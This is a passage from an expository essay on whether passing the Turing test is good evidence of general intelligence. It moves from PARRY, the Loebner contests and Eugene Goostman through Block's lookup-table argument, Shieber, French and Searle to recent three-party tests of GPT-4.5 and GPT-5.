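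- Insults and attempts at control, such as "You belong in a hospital", count as mental harm and raise anger.
- Threats, such as a mention of electric shocks or a question about whether the Mafia knows where the patient is, raise fear.
- Mistrust depends on the other two and rises with them.
- Friendly or neutral remarks make all three fall.

PARRY then chooses one of several prepared lists, based on the remark, the topic and the current values, and picks a sentence from it. If the interviewer has just insulted it, and its anger is high and the other two values are moderate, it might answer "Do you know what you are doing?" from a list of hostile replies. The same question can therefore get a different answer later in an interview, which makes PARRY a more interesting program than ELIZA. A stronger version also had a delusion about the Mafia, and its variables rose more steeply.

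The program's beliefs did not go much deeper than that. Colby and Hilf said it still lacked a richer store of beliefs from which to draw inferences, and they admitted that its grasp of English needed work. Interviewers could enter only one sentence at a time.

In some of the tests that Colby's group ran on PARRY, psychiatrists interviewed it, or read interviews with it, without knowing that a program was involved. They agreed that it was paranoid, which was evidence that PARRY produced the right symptoms, but nobody had asked them whether the patient was human.

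The experiment that made PARRY famous came closer to a Turing test. Eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and PARRY by teletype. To avoid irrelevant questions, the experimenters did not tell them that one was a program. They then sent pairs of transcripts, one from a patient and one from PARRY, to 100 psychiatrists chosen at random from a professional directory and asked which was which. They repeated this with 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, in case psychiatrists knew too little about computers.

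| Judges | Replies | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | 41 | 21 | 20 | 51% |
| Computer scientists | 67 | 32 | 35 | 48% |

The computer scientists were right 48% of the time, a score that popular accounts often attribute to the psychiatrists. Both groups did about as well as chance, but both samples were small. With only 41 psychiatrists judging, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 66%, so the results don't rule out that psychiatrists in general would be right nearly two times in three. All 108 answers also rest on at most eight pairs of transcripts, because only eight psychiatrists had conducted interviews.

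The statistics matter less than the fact that nobody who was looking for a machine could question PARRY. The people who could question it didn't know that they should be looking for one. Colby's group called their tests "Turing-like" and acknowledged that none of them was one of the games Turing had described. Colby and Hilf wrote that in an ideal test, judges who knew both psychiatry and computing would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their model "would not pass such a stringent test".

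PARRY's paranoid character also helped. In one sample interview the doctor asks PARRY how it likes the hospital, and it answers, "I don't communicate very much with others." Repeated replies like this, which don't answer the question, would seem strange from a healthy adult but guarded from a suspicious patient. Shieber points out that people have attributed the psychiatrists' failure to this, because real paranoid patients also give unresponsive answers and change the subject.

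Weizenbaum mocked the experiment in 1974 by announcing a program that simulated infantile autism. It responded as he said such a patient does, "that is, not at all", and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The joke is a little unfair to Colby, who had not claimed that PARRY was intelligent. He was testing a theory of paranoia, so it made sense to compare the program with paranoid patients. But the joke is a good reply to anyone who says PARRY passed the Turing test, because a machine can more easily match a person who reveals little in conversation.

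### The first Loebner contest

Colby also entered the first Loebner contest, at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, with a program that talked about trouble in relationships. It was one of six programs, each limited to a topic its maker had chosen. Rented computers failed, so only two of the four planned human witnesses could take part. After a delay of almost two hours, the organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. The organisers had chosen ten judges without expertise in computing from people who answered a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing.

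Each judge ranked the eight witnesses by how human they seemed, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average, the two humans ranked first and second. PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", ranked third, and five of the ten judges put it on the human side of the line. Two judges thought Colby's program was a person, and one thought a program posing as a seven-year-old was a real child. The judges made eight mistakes in 60 verdicts on machines, or 13%, and five of the eight were about PC Therapist.

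The scoring may have added to the mistakes. Judges knew that at least two of the witnesses were human, and exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of the humans for a machine therefore had to count a program as human to reach two. Epstein, the organiser, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases. Even if both involved PC Therapist, three judges would still have taken it for human without being forced to.

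Joseph Weintraub, a computer consultant from Queens, began PC Therapist in 1986 after playing with ELIZA, which he found repetitive. Zimmer (1992) wrote in *Discover* that the program works out the grammar of each sentence, draws on an enormous stock of remarks, and stores what people say to reuse it. Its replies in the contest transcripts that Shieber printed look cruder than this. When a judge said it had been a long day, the weather was unpleasant and it was time for some fun, the program gave a stock line about the weather, then repeated the sentence about fun with the pronouns swapped and "Why do you need to tell me" in front. When another remark from the same judge ended in "aren't you", the reply ended in "aren't i".

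Mistakes like these gave the program away to only half the judges. Weintraub had cleverly chosen whimsical conversation as his topic. It is a style more than a subject, and his version was a string of remarks with little connection to one another. Nonsense answers that would have been failures in a program about Burgundy wine suited PC Therapist's topic, and when it happened to produce something apt, the judge could take that as wit. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse" and thought that Weintraub deserved to win for spotting the loophole. Epstein told Zimmer that people accept wise men, poets and the mentally ill as human even when they talk nonsense.

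The rule against "trickery or guile" also protected the program. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program, and Weintraub could not think of a way that the rules allowed. He first suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which they also forbade.

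Newspapers reported that a computer had fooled half a human panel, and Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". He won again in 1992, this time with "men vs. women" as his supposed topic.

Weintraub also won in 1995, the first year without a topic limit. Jason Hutchens, whose program won in 1996, wrote an article titled "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". According to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, he thought the imitation game inadequate because it "relies solely on the ability to fool people", which can be very easy. But fooling people was much harder once judges could compare each program with a person and ask about anything. The 2008 winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges who questioned it in five-minute paired conversations.

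### Eugene Goostman

Eugene Goostman came second to Elbot in 2008. Three programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, developed it in Saint Petersburg in 2001. Its persona is a Ukrainian boy of 13 from Odesa, whose father is a gynaecologist and whose pet is a guinea pig. Veselov explained that a boy of thirteen is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The persona provides an excuse for gaps in the program's knowledge and, because English is not the boy's first language, for its grammatical mistakes.

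On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each tested five programs in the three-party format, talking to a program and a hidden human at the same time for five minutes. The program Eugene Goostman convinced ten of the judges (33%) that it was human, and the university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

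Even by the announcement's 30% rule, the program passed by a single judge, because nine out of thirty would have been exactly 30% and the university required more than that. Two years earlier the same program had convinced 29% of judges at a contest at Bletchley Park, and nobody called that a pass. With about thirty judges, the change from 29% to 33% could easily be luck. It was also unclear why this should count as the first pass. PC Therapist had convinced half of its judges in 1991, and in 2011 a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in India, although the audience voted as well as the judges.

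When his contest was likened to earlier ones, Warwick replied that it had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, that it had been independently verified, and above all that nobody had fixed the questions or topics in advance. The last point is fair, because judges in London could ask Eugene Goostman about anything, which the judges in Boston could not do with PC Therapist. His contest is therefore better evidence of how far the early chatbots got than either PARRY's transcripts or the 1991 result. A program with no general ability convinced a third of the people who questioned it for five minutes that it was human, which is well short of the half expected from guessing.

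Critics objected to the character as well as the arithmetic. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the wit might easily fool an untrained judge, but that anyone who knew how such programs work would soon recognize the constant changes of subject as deflection. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a conversation that illustrates this. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, the program replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four, "Maybe, three?", and added a smiley. Aaronson explained that he wanted to make sure he wasn't talking to a chatbot and asked how many legs an ant has. The program gave the same answer as for the camel.

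### Choosing a role that excuses bad answers

Each of these programs plays a character who might naturally give weak answers, which let its makers make it seem more human without improving the answers. ELIZA plays a therapist who asks questions instead of answering them, PARRY a patient who distrusts the doctor, PC Therapist a whimsical conversationalist, and Eugene Goostman a foreign child.

How strongly an irrelevant reply suggests a machine depends on how much more often a machine would give one than a person would. Suppose half of a program's replies miss the point. If an ordinary adult's replies do so one time in fifty, each miss multiplies the odds that the witness is a machine by 25. If the judge believes that a paranoid patient's replies miss the point one time in four, the same miss only doubles the odds, even though the program is no better. Weizenbaum's typewriter is the extreme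 case, because patient and machine are both always silent and the judge learns nothing from the silence.

Dennett had argued that nobody could rig an unrestricted game because there was too much to prepare for. Giving a program a role reduces the preparation, since people don't expect a 13-year-old boy to know much about many subjects. But a role can only explain answers that such a person might really give. Aaronson got past Eugene Goostman's role as a 13-year-old from Odesa by asking whether Mount Everest is bigger than a shoebox, which a real boy of that age would know. This took no trick question or knowledge of programming.

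## Why is fluent conversation weak evidence of general intelligence?

Posing as a foreign child helped Eugene Goostman because it made each weak answer less suspicious. Likewise, passing a whole test is evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that machines with it would pass more often than machines without it. If most machines without it would also pass, the test is nearly useless, even if machines with it pass reliably.

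Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how strongly passing a test indicates general intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of every 1,000 machines that enter a test have general intelligence, so the probability before the test is 10%. Suppose also that 90% of those 100 machines pass, but only 1% of the other 900 do. Then 90 machines with general intelligence and 9 without it pass, so the probability that a machine that passed has general intelligence is 90/99, or about 91%.

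If half of the other 900 machines pass instead, the passes include 450 machines without general intelligence and the same 90 with it. The probability that a passing machine has general intelligence drops to 90/540, or about 17%, even though the machines with general intelligence did equally well in both cases.

Dennett's "quick probe" argument in effect put the chance that a machine without general intelligence would pass the Turing test close to zero. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it depends on what people choose to build. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI designed to track rats across a city. If that AI passed a Turing test, the result would be impressive because it wasn't designed to pass. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the post predicts that the first machines to pass will be built for the purpose. The prediction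 was partly right, since large language models have many other uses but learn by predicting what people write, which is close to practising for the test.

### Block's lookup table

The American philosopher Ned Block designed an imaginary machine that would pass every time without any intelligence at all. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, but Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worked it out in detail. He began by making the test stricter. Human judges can be too easily fooled, as ELIZA's users were, or too quick to reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. Block therefore left the judge's verdict out and asked for something harder, the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might type. His machine has this capacity, and it works as follows:

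1. A very large team of programmers lists every remark with which a judge could open the conversation.
2. They write one sensible reply to each, perhaps the reply that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write a reply to each of those remarks, and go on until the branches cover an hour of typing.
4. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there.

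Block describes a machine that converses using only replies its programmers typed in beforehand, and says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a program that looks up its replies in a table would also need a record of when to print each character, because a person would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He also lists two conditions that the argument for such a program requires. Judges must not compare notes, because the same table would give them all the same answers, and the test must have a fixed time limit. The time limit matters for AGI because a machine with a table built for a one-hour test could seem competent at almost anything for that hour, but would then have no replies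 left.

Block gave a rough count of the possible conversations. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller because it holds only one reply to each of the judge's remarks. But after six sentences from the judge it still has (10¹⁵)⁶ = 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott calculated that 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes in his version, which lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time.

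These numbers did not worry Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just means being able to reply sensibly, then the table would be intelligent, and he thought it plainly would not be. His argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it.

McDermott thinks that Block is wrong even about the imaginary machine. Nobody would have to write the replies by hand, because an automatic procedure could compute and store an intelligent program's answer to every possible remark. The table would then be the same program in another form, though it would stop working sooner, and McDermott argues that people should grant it whatever mental states they grant the original. This is a reasonable objection to Block's confidence, though it's hard to see what would settle the matter. We can judge how strong the evidence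 from a pass is without settling it, because only machines that could actually be tested affect how often machines without general intelligence pass.

### Why no such table could exist

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) defends the test by appealing to the size of the table that Block's machine would need. He accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks how long a test it could pass if it had to fit inside the universe.

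He first estimates how much information the universe could store. On very generous assumptions, it could hold one bit in every cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which any attempt to store information would produce a black hole. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. He then takes English to carry roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. A table for conversations of *n* characters therefore needs about 2ⁿ entries, which reaches 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670. That is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at normal speed.

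The result hardly depends on how much information the universe can hold. Even if the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more than Shieber allowed, the table would cover only about 800 words, which is less than a five-minute conversation.

A table that filled the universe would also take billions of years to fetch a reply. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) estimates that a machine as large as the universe could last about 37 seconds in a Turing test if signals took no time to travel, but only about 27 seconds with the delay included. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage in each cubic centimetre could last less than six seconds.

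But a judge sees only a few conversations, and a machine could have stored those few without storing all the others. Shieber deals with this by treating the test as a random sample of all possible lines of questioning. Suppose a machine could reply sensibly to no more than half of them. It could easily handle three out of four by luck, but this becomes less likely as the sample grows. By Shieber's formula, the chance that it would handle at least three quarters of *k* random ones is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 samples and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

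Success on a large random sample of questions shows that the machine could also have answered most of the questions it wasn't asked. No physical store could hold all those answers, so the machine must have some general capacity to produce replies that nobody stored in it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, an article in the *Rutherford Journal*, credits Copeland with showing that Turing's remarks in the 1952 broadcast already suggest an argument based on limited storage.

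Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another argument against the test might succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that even if nobody can build a complete table, there may be other physically possible ways to simulate intelligence. Block had suggested one, which was to combine a fairly small number of prepared conversations with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Such a machine could do as well as most people without a perfect table, because real people misread questions, get bored and change the subject. PC Therapist was a crude machine of this kind.

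### Machines that learn from human text

Large language models are not lookup tables of Block's kind. Hellström (2024), in *AI and its consequences for the written word*, gives the size of ChatGPT's original training text as about 570 gigabytes, or about 4.6 trillion bits. By Shieber's measure, a table of that size could cover every possible conversation only up to about 42 characters, or eight words. ChatGPT can converse for far longer, so it has to put replies together instead of looking them up. Shieber's argument applies here, so a model that passed a long and varied test would have shown some general capacity.

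Shieber's argument establishes an ability to reply sensibly to arbitrary remarks. He needs a further premise to get from that ability to intelligence, and anyone who uses the test as a proxy for AGI needs a stronger one, since AGI includes work that takes days and produces results that others can check. In people, the ability to converse usually goes together with other abilities. Somebody who talks well about bridges, tax law and chess probably knows something about all of them, because people mostly learn to talk about things by dealing with them. A machine that learned mainly from people's talk might have a different mix of abilities. Hellström recalls the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér's line "what is dimly said is dimly thought", and observes that people now reverse it and take clear writing as a sign of clear thinking. The reversal doesn't follow from Tegnér's line, although it may be true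 in a given case.

Block also gives the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other. He plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are really playing each other. Jones's games are brilliant but are not evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the degree that it "merely echoes the intelligence of another system".

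A language model does much more than Jones because it can combine and adapt what it has learned, but Block's lesson still applies to some degree. When a judge asks a question that thousands of people have already answered in writing, a good reply may come more from their answers than from the model's own ability. A good answer to a new question is better evidence of that ability, because the model has less existing text to draw on. A model that talks well may have broad abilities, but one with much narrower abilities could talk almost as well, at least until somebody asked it something difficult.

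### Why small talk shows so little

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge picks questions at random from everything anyone could ask. If the questions all come from one narrow area, the answers only show how the machine performs in that area. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". When a judge keeps to a line of conversation that the machine's makers have prepared for, the transcript looks convincing but shows nothing about the machine's general abilities. Small talk has much the same effect, even when nobody intends to cheat.

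Small talk mostly requires knowing what people usually say, which is what a language model learns best. It has few right or wrong answers, so a witness asked about the weekend can say it was fine, dull or too short. Turing's addition problem, by contrast, has one correct answer, and his chess problem tests whether the witness can find a good move.

Each pleasantry adds little evidence of general intelligence. Suppose, again for illustration, that 95% of witnesses with general intelligence would reply acceptably to a remark about the weather, and 90% of those without it would too. An acceptable reply then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 95/90, or about 1.06. Ten such replies, if they are independent, raise the probability from 10% to about 16%. A single correct answer to a question that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second could answer would raise it from 10% to 50%.

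Small talk also weakens Shieber's defence against memorising machines, because his defence relies on the enormous number of things a judge might type. If a polite judge chooses from about 100 likely remarks at each turn, a complete table for five turns would have about 100⁵, or ten billion, final replies. At 50 characters each, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, which is less than ChatGPT's training text. Longer chats would need far more, but a program could save space by giving the same reply to many different remarks, as ELIZA did.

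A thousand friendly chats could show almost beyond doubt that a machine is good at friendly chat, but they would still be weak evidence of general intelligence. Yet many judges in Turing test experiments spend much of their time on small talk.

### Capable machines that would fail

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agrees with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he argues that passing depends so heavily on having lived a human life that the test is "virtually useless" for detecting any other kind of intelligence.

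Robert French illustrates the limits of the Turing test with a parable about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they adopt a Seagull Test. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and they certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell the two apart. The test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it would also exclude helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds.

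For the imitation game, French proposes what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people build up through experience. The judge first puts the questions to a group of people and then picks whichever witness gives answers closer to the group's average. French's examples include these:

- People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The judge can measure how long each witness takes over many such pairs.
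- The judge asks how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Neither word exists, so no dictionary helps. French thinks that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", but that it would be hopeless for a glamorous film star.
- The judge asks witnesses to "rate dry leaves as hiding places" on a scale from 0 to 10. French suggests a rating of about 4. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them.

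French argues that the rules could not forbid such questions on the grounds that they have little to do with intelligence, because nobody could separate them from questions that do. Judging how funny a joke is, or how beautiful a line of verse is, depends on the same kind of association, and he argues that answering some of Turing's own sample questions does too.

French concluded that no computer could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) challenged this with a simple program that used the AltaVista search engine, which then indexed about 350 million English web pages. To rate "Flugly", the program counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared close to "actress", "accountant" or "bear" on pages about the right subject, and divided by the number of such pages. Turney then scaled the results from 1 to 10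 with a method he had fixed before running any searches.

| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a nearby "Flu…" word | Pages in all | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| an accountant in a comedy film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

The order matches French's intuitions, although the first two ratings together rest on only five pages. French and his colleague Christophe Labiouse replied in *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* that the program failed on other simple questions of this kind because it did not understand context or how concepts relate. They were probably right about the program, but Turney's broader idea was that human writing preserves many of the associations people get from experience, and language models use those associations far more than his program did. In *Moving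 Beyond the Turing Test*, French later accepted that a computer with enough recorded data about people's lives could answer questions about feelings and reactions that computers once could not. He added that there will always be "unfair" questions, such as one that tells the witness to hold up both hands.

French's prediction about what machines could never answer is therefore weaker now, but his point about seagulls still holds. Turney himself agreed that a truly alien intellect would fail the test. A machine might be able to do most intellectual work and still give strange ratings to teddy bears' names. As the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions, it might also fail simply because it refused to lie when the judge asked whether it was a machine.

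According to the encyclopedia, complaints of this kind don't count against Turing, because he never claimed that every intelligent machine would pass. That is a fair defence of Turing, but it is less help to people who use the test as a benchmark, since they want to learn from low scores as well as high ones.

The test can therefore pass machines that lack general intelligence and fail machines that have it. The table extends the Bayesian example to show how these errors combine. It keeps the starting probability of 10% and adds a case in which only 20% of machines with general intelligence pass, because most are too unlike people. All pass rates are illustrative.

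| Pass rate with general intelligence | Pass rate without it | Probability of general intelligence after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 4% | 15% |

In the third row, a pass is still good evidence of general intelligence, but a failure barely changes the starting figure. In the last row, skilled imitators pass more often than capable machines that don't resemble people, so passing makes general intelligence less likely and failing makes it more likely.

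### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known objection to the test, from the philosopher John Searle, concerns understanding rather than general intelligence. In a 1980 paper, Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room with a set of rules written in English. People outside pass in Chinese symbols on pieces of paper, and the person follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that the replies look like a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so it could pass the test in Chinese without understanding a word.

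In his Chinese room argument, Searle grants that a program could pass the Turing test but doubts that it would understand anything. According to Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Searle's target was the view that the mind is a computer program, that the brain doesn't matter and that the Turing test is decisive.

Searle's Chinese room argument matters a great deal to people who want to know whether a machine has a mind, but it has little bearing on whether conversation is a good sign of other abilities. AGI is defined by performance, and if the room could design a safe bridge in Chinese, the bridge would stand up whether or not anyone in the room understood the plans. The argument also gives no reason to prefer another test of ability over conversation. The person following the rules could equally well sit a law exam or write software, and someone who accepts the argument should doubt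 that any of these results show understanding.

Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. Some people think it is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child who coughs may be faking one. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, where it makes no sense to say that someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour was only pretending to be fluent. Searle treats understanding like a cold, but general ability is more like fluency, provided that the examiner has tested more than a few phrases.

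### Moor's defence

The philosopher James Moor offered a more modest defence of the test in 1976. He treated a pass as "a source of good inductive evidence" that a machine thinks, but not as proof. This evidence is defeasible, meaning that later discoveries can outweigh it. In Moor's example, a machine passes the test, but it later turns out that a person was controlling it remotely. It was reasonable to believe that the machine could think before this discovery, but people should then reconsider.

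Moor pointed out that, on his interpretation of the test, nobody has to call Block's machine intelligent just because it passes. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that this supports his interpretation less than he supposed, because every interpretation has the same advantage as long as it doesn't make passing logically sufficient for intelligence. That is true, but Moor's interpretation still has the advantage even if others share it.

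Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that passing the test is evidence of thought only if thought is the best explanation for the pass. He believed a better explanation was that the machine is following a computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence explains the result at least as well. Stalker's alternative is weak because both explanations can be true, since a machine might be intelligent because of the procedure it follows.

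A better rival explanation is that the machine has learned how people talk without learning to do most of the other things people can do. When Moor wrote in 1976, nobody knew how to build such a machine, so it was sensible to give this explanation little weight. Language models have made it a serious possibility, so a transcript that would have been strong evidence of general intelligence in 1976 is weaker evidence now.

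According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the strength of the evidence from a Turing test depends on factors including the length of the questioning, the skill of the judge and the human witness, and the number of separate sessions. A machine that does well in many long games against skilled opponents provides much stronger evidence of general intelligence than one that wins a single short game against beginners. Adding sessions can make a lucky pass arbitrarily unlikely. But if a machine can reliably pass without general intelligence, only harder and more varied questions will expose it.

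## Have language models passed the test?

Language models have passed the Turing test in the usual sense of the term. Judges in a large three-party experiment could not reliably tell two language models from people, and they chose one of the models as the human more often than they chose the real humans. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, and an earlier version had circulated since March 2025. But both models needed written instructions about what sort of person to imitate, and researchers disagree about whether the result has much to do with intelligence.

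### The experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university. They then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness.

The judge's screen was split into two chat windows, one connected to another participant and the other to a machine. The judge sent the first message in each window, and after that each player could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The participant and the machine could not see each other's conversations with the judge. The machines waited before replying, with longer waits for longer messages, so that instant answers did not give them away. After five minutes, or sooner if the judge was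 ready, the judge picked the human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Judges did not find out after each game whether they had been right.

Jones and Bergen tested three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. They also tested a modern copy of ELIZA running Weizenbaum's DOCTOR script.

The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also included the instructions that human players received, a description of the chat interface, recent news, and facts the players would share, such as their pay or the psychology courses on offer that term. The persona prompt also told the model how to write and what human character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture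 and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study and kept the ones that did best.

They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they publicly recorded their predictions before collecting the data. This is especially useful in a Turing test because Turing left the pass mark vague, so researchers who had already seen the results could pick whichever standard the machine met. Their main prediction was that judges would do no better than chance against models with the persona prompt. They also tested a stronger claim, that these models would win more than half of their games.

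The 1,023 games they analysed had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. The table combines both groups of participants.

| Machine | Prompt | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 254 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 247 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 123 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 141 | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 133 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 125 | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both groups. LLaMa did so only with the online participants. It won 45% of its games with the undergraduates, who were better judges overall. This was not significantly below half, so LLaMa met the main standard for passing in both groups.

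### When finding nothing counts as a pass

Researchers conclude that a machine has passed a three-party test when they find no evidence that judges pick it as the human less than 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. This null result is weak evidence on its own, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference or the judges may not have been trying.

GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of its 76 games with the online participants, or 42%. This was not significantly below chance, so by the main standard alone it passed with that group. If it had kept winning 42% of its games, the shortfall would have become significant after about 110 games, and it would have failed. The standard therefore makes a small study easier for a machine to pass than a large one, when the reverse should be true.

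The same caution applies to LLaMa's result with the undergraduates. The model won 49 of 108 games, so the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from roughly 36% to 55%. The data are consistent with undergraduates in general picking the human almost two times in three.

ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges were trying. If they had all been choosing at random, ELIZA would have won about half of its games. It won 23%, significantly less than half in both groups, so the judges could identify a machine in this format.

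Some judges may still have guessed. If half of them had tossed a coin and the other half had always spotted ELIZA, it would have won 25% of its games, which is close to its actual score. Jones and Bergen think some judges may have been gullible or inattentive, though others had a reason for choosing ELIZA, such as that it was too rude to be an AI. But guessing can only pull a win rate towards 50%, so it could make a poor imitator look better than it is but couldn't produce GPT-4.5's 73%. That is the study's strongest result, partly because it is significantly above chance.

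ELIZA is also so crude that judges who spotted it might still have missed a subtle difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that a null result can arise in two ways. The human and the machine may write so similarly that nobody could tell them apart, or their writing may differ in ways the judge fails to use.

To find out which was happening, the researchers collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. They kept only correct answers and paired each GPT answer with a person's answer about the same story. More than 3,800 people then judged one pair each. The researchers measured the judges' sensitivity (d′), which is how well the judges could tell human from machine, independent of any bias towards one answer. A sensitivity of zero means the judges couldn't tell them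 apart.

When judges had to pick the human's answer, their sensitivity was 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. Most of the information that distinguished the answers was still there, but the human judges missed it. A simple statistical model that used twelve features of the text, such as length and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. When GPT-5 judged its own answers against people's, its sensitivity was 2.01.

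These were single written answers rather than live chats, and nobody had told the models to imitate people, so we can't assume that GPT-4.5's chats with the persona prompt contained equally clear signs of a machine. But Zhao and colleagues show that people can score close to chance on texts that a better judge could easily tell apart. A Turing test can therefore show only that a machine was indistinguishable from a person to the judges who took part.

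### Beating real people

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because judges can't observe humanity directly. They compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs write. If a machine writes like a judge's idea of a person and unlike their idea of an AI, the judge may choose it as the human over a real person who sounds stiff or evasive.

People also vary in how human they seem to judges. Suppose that judges scored every witness from 1 to 10 for how human it seemed, that GPT-4.5 always scored 7, and that 73% of people scored below 7. GPT-4.5 would then win 73% of its games, even though more than a quarter of people seemed more human than it did. If the same two people competed repeatedly as witnesses, one of them would probably win more often too.

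A win rate of 73% means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people in one sense. Anyone who knew about the pattern could pick the witness who seemed *less* human as the human and be right in 73% of the games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that on a strict reading of indistinguishability, GPT-4.5 could even be said to have failed. That would be a strange reason to fail it, since the judges responded to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it faced but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

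The contest was also uneven, because GPT-4.5 had a persona carefully chosen to seem human and the human witnesses did not. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done equally well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### Longer games and newer models

Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses at once, so Jones and Bergen ran another preregistered experiment with a 15-minute limit. They recruited 205 new participants through Prolific and did not let judges finish early. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness.

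| Machine | Prompt | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | persona | 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 151 | 56% |
| ELIZA | none | 95 | 17% |

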